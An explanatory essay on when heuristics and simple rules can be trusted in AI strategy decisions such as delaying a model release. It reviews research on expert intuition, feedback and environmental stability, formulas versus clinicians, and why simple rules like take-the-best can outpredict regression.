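# Feedback and environmental stability as conditions for trusting heuristics in AI strategy

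## The question and the concepts it depends on

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a way of deciding that ignores part of the available information. Doctors, investors and firefighters rely on heuristics every day, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when to trust the resulting judgments. One influential answer is that people have good reason to trust a practised judgment when the environment is regular, similar cases recur, and mistakes are discovered quickly.

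AI strategy often lacks these features. The term covers the high-level choices that laboratories, governments, funders and individuals make about building, releasing, governing or slowing advanced AI. Many of these choices are new and made only once, and their results may take years to show. Can heuristics still be trusted under these conditions? Is the usual alternative, working out expected values, any more reliable?

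### A release decision

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in August 2026. It could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, posed critical cybersecurity risks, and it slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. That same month, Anthropic, a rival laboratory, concluded that its own most capable models did not require a pause, provided that it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

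Altman's remark is roughly a simple rule. A sharper version is that a laboratory should not release a model until it can rule out that the model has a dangerous capability. To follow this rule, the laboratory only needs to know whether its tests have excluded the capability. It ignores the benefits to customers, the size of the possible harm, and the chance that a competitor will release something similar next month. The rule meant waiting in Astra's case in August.

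Someone who prefers to calculate needs all the information that the rule leaves out. Take some invented numbers. Let the benefit of releasing now, compared with waiting, be worth 1 unit, and let a serious cyberattack cost 1,000 units. Write *p* for the probability that an immediate release leads to an attack that waiting would have prevented. The expected value of releasing now is then

1 − 1,000*p*

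which is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If the laboratory's experts put *p* anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the answer runs from +0.9 to −9, and the calculation favours release or delay depending on whom the laboratory asks. Long-run effects make this worse. An early release might push rivals to hurry, or it might give defenders time to fix their software before a worse model arrives. Add a term *L* for effects of that sort, let *L* lie anywhere between −5 and +5, and it can reverse the verdict even when everyone agrees on *p*.

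OpenAI eventually chose something between release and delay. On September 1 it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. It will be hard to learn whether that was right. If no serious attack follows, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. The same choice also keeps recurring in harder forms. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that their unreleased models were too dangerous to release at all.

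### The terms

Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define *heuristics* as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. For example, a fielder trying to catch a ball could in principle work out where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, describe a simpler method, in which the fielder fixes their eyes on the ball and runs so that the viewing angle stays constant. This brings the fielder to the right spot without considering any other variable. Neth and Gigerenzer's definition of a heuristic is narrower, because it adds that the resulting decisions are accurate and robust under uncertainty. The wider definition is more useful here because the narrower one already implies that heuristics deserve trust, which is the question being asked.

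*Skilled intuition* is a judgment that comes to mind at once because experience has taught the person to recognise the situation. For example, most people can hear that a friend on the phone is tired, but few could list the features of the voice that reveal it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who give this example in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, hold that such skill develops only where the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them.

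A *simple rule* is a heuristic that someone has put into words. One example is "Divide the money equally", which Neth and Gigerenzer trace to the Talmud. An investor who follows it puts the same sum into each of *N* funds, regardless of how they performed last year. The philosophy paper *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants an apple that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound. She looks at apples one at a time and buys the first that meets all four criteria. Organisations also use simple rules. At one time, the technology company Cisco's rule was to acquire only firms with at most 75 employees, at least 75 percent of them engineers.

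A skilled intuition belongs to the person whose experience produced it, and that person often cannot explain it. In contrast, anyone can copy a simple rule, test it on old cases, or apply it in a field where nobody has experience. Rules are both attractive and dangerous because people can use them in such fields.

*Explicit calculation* means choosing by listing the possible outcomes of each option, giving them probabilities and values, and comparing the options' expected values. For example, a buyer might turn down a $60 warranty on a washing machine because there is a 10 percent chance of needing a $300 repair, which gives an expected cost of $30. Calculation works well here because repair costs are easy to look up and breakdowns are common enough for someone to have counted them.

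Without that knowledge, the buyer faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people do not know the possible outcomes or their probabilities, or cannot agree on them. Roulette is risky but not deeply uncertain, because every outcome and every probability is known. Neth and Gigerenzer report that Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of modern expected-utility theory, thought even planning a picnic was outside the theory's proper range, because something may happen that the planner never thought to list. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives a higher-stakes example. Planners had to decide how high to build London's defences against the Thames for the next hundred years. A low wall would expose the historic centre to floods and a high one would waste billions of pounds, yet climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. The term *L* in the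 release calculation is a small example of deep uncertainty.

The last term, *ecological rationality*, is the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Neth and Gigerenzer illustrate it with a quiz question about whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants. About 60 percent of a sample of Americans correctly chose Detroit, compared with 80 to 90 percent of British and German respondents. Many of the Europeans had never heard of Milwaukee and picked the name they knew, which works because large cities tend to be better known abroad. The same rule would do no better than guessing if the question were which city has colder winters, because how well known a city is abroad is unrelated to how cold it gets.

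### Four researchers and one word

Much of the disagreement over heuristics arises because researchers use the word for different things. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, meant a method of cutting down a search. Neither a chess player nor a computer program can examine every line of play, so both need a way to pick out a few promising moves and ignore the rest. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) describes the programs that Simon wrote with Allen Newell on this principle. Simon also proposed the apple shopper's procedure of setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it, which he named satisficing. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the person, because neither alone explains the behaviour.

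The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a heuristic as a way of answering a hard question by substituting an easier one. He and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and reported the result as a grade. Since early reading predicts university grades only weakly, a better guess would be much closer to the average student's. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky granted that such shortcuts are generally useful, but their experiments looked for the errors, which gave the word a bad name in psychology.

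Gary Klein, also a psychologist, made his reputation by studying fire commanders and other professionals at work, and he admired what he saw. He studies skilled intuition, which he and Kahneman explicitly distinguish from heuristics in Kahneman's sense. When a commander senses that a floor is about to give way, Klein attributes this to recognition built up over years of fires, not to swapping one question for another. Under the broad definition above, such recognition still counts as a heuristic if it leaves information out. The difference in labels matters because the well-known conditions, a regular environment and good feedback, are conditions for skilled intuition. Kahneman and Klein did not try to determine when a written rule such as "divide the money equally" deserves trust.

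Gerd Gigerenzer, for many years a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, has worked mainly on rules like that one. He insists on stating each heuristic precisely enough to test it against more elaborate methods, and he complains that Kahneman's heuristics are too vague to be proved wrong. He is also far more optimistic about heuristics than Kahneman is, and argues that people need them most when they face uncertainty that nobody can calculate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a statistical reason why a rule that ignores information can predict better than a method that uses all of it.

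### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument against relying on heuristics in AI strategy takes four steps.

1. Heuristics earned people's trust in regular, repeated settings with good feedback.
2. Much of AI strategy lacks these features.
3. So the trust that heuristics earned in those settings does not carry over to AI strategy.
4. So the case for preferring simple rules to explicit calculation in AI strategy is weaker.

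A setting is regular, or stable, if the relations between cues, actions and outcomes stay the same over time. Feedback is information about how a judgment or action turned out. It can be slow or ambiguous. It can also be selective, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. People need feedback to learn how cues and actions relate to outcomes, but what they learn will be out of date by the time they need it unless the setting is stable.

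Step 3 rests on the familiar idea that judgment gained from experience may not carry over to new conditions. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who enter a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters may have decades of experience and excellent judgment, but none of it came from buildings in that state. The online discussion *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises the same doubt about people who want to improve the very long-run future. Even if common-sense moral rules have served people well in ordinary life, that success may not extend to consequences on a scale where nobody has ever checked the results.

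In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that people who cannot foresee the long-term effects of their actions may still decide rationally by using heuristics that simplify or leave out those effects. They focus on ordinary decision-makers and mundane choices. Extending their defence to a laboratory with a model like Astra requires a further argument, and steps 1 to 3 give a reason to doubt that one is available.

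Step 4 is still a modest claim. Even if it is true, simple rules may still be the better choice, only with less support than their defenders supposed. It also compares simple rules with calculation, so it depends on how well calculation does under the same conditions, which steps 1 to 3 don't cover.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

A critic can question whether all heuristics need these conditions. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* lists three standard grounds for using heuristics. They give good decisions for little effort, people often cannot carry out anything more complex, and in some situations the simpler method is more accurate even when effort is not a constraint. Only some of these grounds seem to depend on trust earned through feedback. The investor who divides money equally has learned nothing from past returns and does not need to. Neth and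 Gigerenzer go further and say that high uncertainty and scarce data tend to favour simple methods, which would make step 2 an argument for simple rules. But they also require the rule to match its environment, and a defender of the argument will ask how anyone can establish that match before the environment has produced any results.

Step 2 is a factual claim, and it may be too broad, because "AI strategy" covers very different kinds of decisions. OpenAI can find out in weeks whether testers can use Astra to break into a computer, and can check again with the next model, but it may never find out whether the release made competition between laboratories more reckless. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals usually have skill at some of their tasks and little at others; auditors, for instance, may be better at checking accounts receivable than at spotting fraud. If AI strategy divides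 up in the same way, the argument will hold for some decisions and fail for others, and we will need to work out which are which.

Calculation may need the same conditions as heuristics. Kahneman and Klein list the conditions necessary for replacing human judgment with a statistical formula, including confidence that the formula contains the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. These conditions apply to prediction formulas. An expected-value estimate can do without a body of similar cases if someone supplies the probabilities by judgment, but then that judgment needs its own justification. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) questions both methods. He argues that a heuristic's support for an action is no reason to expect good consequences unless there is some ground for thinking that the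 heuristic tracks them, and that a precise expected value is arbitrary when people grasp the possible outcomes only coarsely. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about all consequences has no justified preference, on those grounds, between any two actions, although other norms such as honesty can still guide a choice. If he is right, simple rules lose their support in AI strategy, but that is no reason to trust calculation more.

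## Studies of professionals: when experience produces sound judgment

The argument's first step is that heuristics earned people's trust in regular, repeated settings with good feedback. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychologists who studied professionals' judgments. Some, including Klein, watched experts at work and tried to explain their successes. Others, including Kahneman, compared experts with statistical formulas and found that the experts usually did worse. In their joint paper, Klein and Kahneman try to work out how both groups could be right.

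### Intuition as recognition

Research on successful intuition began with chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, and found that masters considered fewer but better moves than novices. William Chase and Herbert Simon later briefly showed players a board and asked them to recall it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces stood at random. So the masters' advantage came from patterns they had learned to recognise, which Chase and Simon estimated at 50,000 to 100,000, and good moves came to mind along with the patterns.

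Klein found something similar among fire commanders. In 1986 he and two colleagues published a study of how commanders choose what to do when they have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one course of action, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. That one came from a decade or more of fires they had fought or imagined. They then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work they acted on it, if it had a flaw they tried to fix it, and if they couldn't fix it they went on to the next idea. This is close to what Simon called satisficing, except that experience makes a good option come to mind first.

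Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein recount that researchers took the nurses back through particular cases and listed the signs the nurses had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and then wrote a training programme for new staff, turning a skilled intuition into something close to a set of stated rules.

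Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues, who say things like "if she had been there, the fire wouldn't have spread so far". This is enough to separate strong commanders from weak ones, but not to show that the strong ones did as well as they could have. Kahneman and Klein accept that an experienced clinician might beat every novice and still lose to a simple formula. Larrick and Feiler add that an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently, and impress other astrologers, without predicting anything. The evidence for the nurses' skill is stronger because blood tests could later prove them right or wrong, but interviews about remembered cases are a poor way to find out how often the nurses raised false alarms.

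### The two conditions

If skilled intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the person must have had the chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions follow from this. They describe an environment with reliable cues as having high *validity*, and they say that learning the cues takes long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Researchers still rely on these conditions. For example, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses them to say when expert intuition is valid.

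Fires and sick infants meet the first condition. A building about to collapse probably gives some early sign, and so does an infant with an infection. Stocks don't meet it, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would buy it until the price already reflected that information. Stock pickers get excellent feedback, since they can look up an unambiguous price at any moment, but they still can't acquire the skill because there is no reliable pattern to learn.

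Experience can produce sound judgment on one question but not on a slightly different one. Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can learn to value a company, because earnings, investment and competition are informative and a fairly simple rule captures the best estimate. But predicting whether the company's share price will rise next year is nearly impossible to do consistently, even though the analyst may be looking at the same figures.

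An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because skilled players make better bets, although any one bet may lose. Similarly, people could be skilled at deciding on AI releases even though nobody can predict exactly how a release will turn out. That depends on whether some cues reliably indicate that a good outcome is more likely.

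It is hard to establish an environment's validity in advance. For fires and stocks, Kahneman and Klein can argue from how buildings and markets work. For long-range political forecasting, they argue from results. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study did no better than newspaper readers, so the environment is probably unpredictable. This inference is reasonable, but it makes the first condition less useful, because if we learn that an environment has low validity by watching experts fail in it, we can't also use its low validity to predict that they will fail. In a new field with no track record, we can only argue from how the field works, and people who disagree about how AI competition works will also disagree about its validity.

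The conditions do not guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who saw plenty of players and had ample opportunity to learn how they turned out. Many scouts still gave too much weight to a player's appearance and too little to things that mattered more.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts can feel sure of an intuition that is unsound. Kahneman learned this in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching the field tests and interviewing a candidate, he felt strongly that he knew the man and could foresee how he would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt the same conviction about each new candidate. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

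Part of the explanation is that confidence depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Five reports that repeat one rumour can leave a reader very sure because they are consistent. Another part is that an intuitive answer usually comes with no sign of whether it is based on years of practice or on swapping a hard question for an easy one, as people do when they guess Julie's grades.

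Some professionals have well-founded confidence. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. When meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. Meteorologists forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right, so they can correct their confidence as well as their forecasts. Without that kind of feedback, a strategist's certainty is very little evidence that the strategist is right. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment in which the judgment was made and at the person's history of learning about it.

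### Which occupations develop real expertise

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations to find out where experience produces expertise. He found evidence of it among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau argued that this explained why researchers had long disagreed about experts. Those who thought experts were impressive had mostly studied fields like physics, while those who thought experts were error-prone had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology.

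He then listed the features of the tasks that separated the two groups.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | The thing they judge changes |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
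| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem divides into parts | The problem does not divide into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Much of AI strategy belongs in the right-hand column. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a model must predict how rivals, regulators and attackers will behave, and it faces each combination of model and rivals only once. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used research on such task features to argue that experts' predictions of when AI will arrive are likely to be very unreliable.

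But Shanteau's comparison can't show which of the ten features accounts for good judgment, because he compared about twenty existing occupations and the features tend to occur together. Soil judges, for example, assess an object that stays the same, but they also assess many similar samples and can send one to a laboratory for analysis. Good feedback about a changing technology may still help a strategist learn if feedback is what matters, but it won't help much if stability is. Later work, including Thomas and Lawrence's *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (2018), also uses task features to explain why professions differ in skill, but separating the features requires experiments that vary them one at a time.

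Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill *fractionated expertise*. Even weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration, predict temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail.

Klein and Kahneman worry about different consequences. Klein considers professionals who do the same task every day and then meet an unfamiliar case. He believes that real experts are often good at noticing that something does not fit, as when a physician realises that a patient's symptoms match no familiar disease. Kahneman considers professionals who use knowledge that serves one purpose for another. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and get plenty of feedback on predictions about next week. That feedback builds confidence, which the analyst then carries over to predictions about the next decade,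 where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. People who run AI laboratories face the same temptation. They quickly find out whether a training run worked or a product sold, and they could easily feel equally sure about how a release will affect international competition.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with making this comparison a central question in applied psychology.

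In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues returned to the question in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, with a much larger collection of studies of human health and behaviour. They found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count of the 136 studies, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65.

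The older evidence has weaknesses. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues looked at earlier reviews of research on predicting violence and other offending. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious methodological problems. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' judgments. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a later meta-analysis, avoided that problem by including only studies that directly compared formal tools with unaided judgment. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before seeing the results. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools again predicted violence and general offending better than unaided judgment did. The main finding seems secure, at least for predictions about people.

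Formulas outperform professionals partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated the clinician's judgments, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so the clinicians probably applied their knowledge inconsistently.

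A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose that a clinician's judgment *J* is the sum of a consistent part *M*, which the formula captures, and random variation that has nothing to do with either *M* or the true outcome *Y*. Then the correlations obey

*r*(*J*, *Y*) = *r*(*M*, *Y*) × *r*(*J*, *M*)

If the formula's predictions correlate 0.5 with the outcome, and the clinician's judgments correlate 0.8 with the formula's predictions, the clinician's judgments correlate only 0.4 with the outcome. The clinician would do better by following the formula.

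The other reason is that statistical analysis of many cases can detect cues too weak for people to notice. This advantage matters most where validity is low. Kahneman and Klein stress that the studies don't show clinicians missing strong, obvious cues, which people usually find if they get enough practice and quick feedback. They add that formulas also outperform people in highly predictable environments, where people do worse only because their attention lapses. Their example is automatic trains at airports.

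A formula can therefore work with weaker cues than skilled intuition can, but it needs more in other respects. According to Kahneman and Klein, it requires the right variables, a measurable outcome, similar past cases, fairly stable conditions, and benefits that justify the cost of building it.

Loan decisions meet the conditions of feedback and stability well. Banks have many past loans, and a borrower either repays or defaults. Kahneman and Klein think that replacing loan officers with formulas has made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. A decision about whether to slow the development of advanced AI has no comparable set of past cases, and the circumstances around it may change within months. Even where a formula works, Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor it in case the environment changes, and they warn that people become less vigilant once decisions are automated.

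These studies are evidence that a consistent rule, fitted to many past cases, beats unaided intuition. They don't support explicit calculation, because Meehl's formulas used only part of the available information and so count as simple rules under the broad definition of a heuristic. The formulas also predicted an outcome, and nobody used them to compare the expected values of different actions. The studies don't show whether a simple rule beats a fuller calculation, or what happens when there are no past cases to fit.

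### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a New York physician became famous for detecting typhoid before anyone else could. He believed the disease showed on the tongue, so he felt the tongues of patients on the ward and predicted who would fall ill. His predictions were always right because he did not wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and people can link it to the right action. The physician saw many cases with apparently clear results, and this experience made him more confident in a false belief.

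*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the distinction more precise by separating the *learning setting* (L), where a person picks up information, from the *target setting* (T), where the person uses it. An environment is kind if the two settings match and wicked if they differ systematically. In the paper's main example, a personnel manager has noticed how past applicants' test scores relate to their performance at work, and now uses the test to choose new staff. The two settings can relate in six ways.

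**A. The settings match exactly.** The test predicted performance perfectly in the past and still does.

**B. The settings match apart from random error.** People with higher scores tend to do better, but with exceptions in both directions. This environment is also kind, because nothing consistently biases what the manager learns.

**C. The learning setting is missing some cases.** The manager hired only people who scored above 10, so she doesn't know how the others would have done and may be rejecting excellent workers without ever finding out.

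**D. The target setting is only part of the learning setting.** The local university has lowered its admission standards, and the strongest candidates no longer apply. The manager doesn't know this and still expects the range of candidates she used to see.

**E. The settings overlap, but each has features the other lacks.** The people she hired did well partly because they were given excellent mentors, which was unrelated to the test. Self-fulfilling predictions, including the typhoid doctor's, belong in this category.

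**F. The settings have nothing in common.** The manager judges applicants by their looks, which are unrelated to how well they work.

More experience helps in case B, because random errors tend to average out. It may not help in cases C to F, where a larger sample can repeat the same distortion. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. When a product sells out, the manager cannot see how many more customers wanted it. Over time, managers therefore underestimate demand, even when they have training in supply-chain management and a financial incentive to get the answer right.

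A "kind" environment can still be unpredictable. Hogarth and colleagues note that if case B contains enough random error, people may predict worse there than in some wicked environments. Kahneman and Klein's first condition is still needed because someone can have an accurate record of the past, as a stock picker does, and find nothing useful in it.

Several of the cases have close parallels in AI strategy. If a laboratory holds back every model that fails a safety test, it never learns what those models would have done, which is case C. Hogarth and colleagues also put predictions beyond the range of past data in case C, and judging a model more capable than any before it requires such predictions. Case E could arise if a laboratory speeds up because it expects its rivals to race, provokes them into racing, and concludes that it was right all along.

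A changing environment is usually wicked, but Hogarth and colleagues say it can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from the learning setting. For example, a farmer who has lived through several years knows in January roughly what the weather will be like in July. By the same reasoning, a steady rise in AI capabilities would undermine experience less than a sudden break in the trend. Step 2 of the argument therefore requires not only that AI changes quickly, but also that people can't learn to anticipate the changes.

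People can sometimes improve a poor learning environment. Hogarth and Emre Soyer let volunteers watch the outcomes of chance processes one after another, and they then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Flight simulators similarly let pilots crash without getting hurt. But a simulator's designer has to know how the real system behaves. We know enough about aircraft to build flight simulators, whereas a simulation of a race between AI laboratories would largely reproduce its designer's assumptions.

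People can also learn from others' experience. They can know that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it, and Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students start from thousands of past studies. A strategist facing a new decision might likewise borrow lessons from people who worked with other technologies. Those technologies would then be the learning setting and AI the target, so the strategist would again have to ask whether the two match. Collective lessons can also be wrong for a long time. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and before the housing crash, financial firms widely used an elegant formula for investment risk that did not account for how mortgage failures could spread.

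### Strategic decisions and stated rules

In an interview with Kahneman and Klein, McKinsey Quarterly asked whether decisions about entering a market, buying a company or investing in research take place in high-validity environments. Klein answered that none of them really do, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. In his view, executives should treat a gut feeling as one piece of information and imagine how each option could go wrong before acting on it.

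Kahneman was less trusting, especially about unique or nearly unique problems. He worried that an executive might feel sure of a new product without considering that a competitor could already be ahead. He also thought that organisations tend to promote people who took big risks and got lucky, and that everyone then believes, in hindsight, that these people have good judgment. If he is right, a long and successful career is weaker evidence of strategic skill than it looks.

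The interview also briefly discusses stated rules, which most of these studies do not cover. Nobody learned a rule like equal division from past returns, so a misleading record of returns cannot distort it, but the rule still has to suit the case.

Klein and Kahneman disagree about whether low validity makes checklists more useful or less. Klein likes checklists for pilots before take-off, but doubts their value in complex and ambiguous situations. Following a checklist means taking a given action if some condition holds, and he thinks it takes expertise to tell whether it does. Kahneman believes that people need checklists most in low-validity situations, because a checklist can restrain overconfidence, though it can't prevent every error. His checklist would cover the process of deciding, with questions such as whether the information comes from several independent sources or from one source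 repeated. In the interview, neither cites a study that tests whether checklists help more when validity is low.

A rule against releasing a model until the laboratory can rule out a dangerous capability can stop an overconfident executive who simply feels that the model is safe. But someone still has to judge whether the tests have ruled the capability out, and that judgment needs valid cues and good feedback as much as any other.

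## Statistical theory: why a simple rule can beat a fuller calculation

Meehl and his successors compared simple formulas with people. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared simple rules with fuller calculations. They expected the rules to save effort but be slightly less accurate. Instead, the rules on average predicted slightly better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing several pieces of evidence. The reason involves how much each method must learn from past cases, so it also helps to show what happens when those cases are few, late or out of date.

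### Tallying and take-the-best

Suppose someone has to guess which of two high schools, A or B, has the higher dropout rate, and knows each school's attendance, writing scores, family incomes and class sizes. *Tallying* counts these cues as votes:

1. Settle the direction of each cue, for instance that lower attendance goes with more dropouts.
2. Count the cues that point to A and the cues that point to B.
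3. Choose the school with the higher count, or toss a coin if the counts are equal.

*Take-the-best* bases the decision on a single cue:

1. Rank the cues by validity.
2. Compare the schools on the top cue. If they don't differ, move to the next cue.
3. Stop at the first cue on which they differ, and choose the school it points to.

Validity here describes a single cue, whereas Kahneman and Klein use the term for a whole environment. A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it got right, excluding pairs in which both schools had the same value for that cue. If attendance differed in 50 past pairs and pointed to the right school in 40 of them, its validity is 40/50, or 0.8.

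Take-the-best and tallying can disagree. Suppose attendance is the most valid cue, followed by writing scores, family income and class size. School A has lower attendance, the writing scores are equal, and school B has poorer families and larger classes. Take-the-best picks A on attendance alone, while tallying picks B because two cues point to B and only one points to A.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, make the rules easier to compare by treating both as sets of weights. Each cue scores +1 if it points to A, −1 if it points to B and 0 if it points to neither. Each score is multiplied by the cue's weight, and the results are added up. A positive total means A. Tallying gives every cue a weight of 1, so the total is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. Take-the-best behaves as if the weights were 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the total is 8 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 5. Each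 of these weights is larger than the sum of the later ones, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one.

Multiple regression can use any weights, and it uses those that best fit the past cases. It also allows for overlap between cues. If poor families and large classes nearly always go together, regression can treat them as largely one piece of evidence, whereas tallying counts them as two.

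### The comparison on twenty datasets

Robin Dawes and other psychologists reported in the 1970s that giving every predictor equal weight predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Dawes's comparison was slightly unfair, because he tested regression on new data but did not do the same for equal weighting. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by having each method learn from part of a dataset and then make predictions about the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the study used 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a regression textbook. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts.

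*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the average results. "Minimalist" works like take-the-best but uses the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

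Regression fit the original cases best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new cases, while the accuracy of each simple rule fell four. Regression had *overfitted*, meaning that it had fitted accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. Experienced decision theorists did not expect this result. When Gigerenzer's group asked them to predict how take-the-best would do, they consistently said it would do five to ten points worse than regression.

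The margins are small, though, and tallying won by a single point. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves say the useful question is where each method wins. That depends partly on the number of past cases. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, on house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both had learned from 20 cases, but worse when both had learned from 100.

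### Bias, variance and noise

A short derivation shows why the number of cases matters. Let *Y* be the outcome, made up of a true value *f* and random noise *e* that averages zero. Let *P* be a method's prediction. *P* depends on which past cases the method happened to learn from, so a different sample would have given a different *P*. Write *m* for the average prediction over all the samples that might have turned up. The error on a new case is then

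*Y* − *P* = (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *P*) + *e*

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and take the average. The cross-products drop out, because *m* − *P* and *e* each average zero and have nothing to do with each other. What remains is

expected squared error = (*f* − *m*)² + variance of *P* + variance of *e*

or *bias² + variance + noise*. Bias is how far the method is wrong on average. Variance is how much its predictions change with the particular sample. No method can do anything about the noise. A biased method in this sense need not be irrational or prejudiced. It may just be too simple to match the truth exactly.

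Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted polynomials of different degrees. A quadratic has too few bends to follow a cubic, so it is biased. A degree-10 polynomial can follow the cubic exactly and has no bias, but it also fits the noise in each sample. The quadratic predicted new temperatures better than the degree-10 polynomial.

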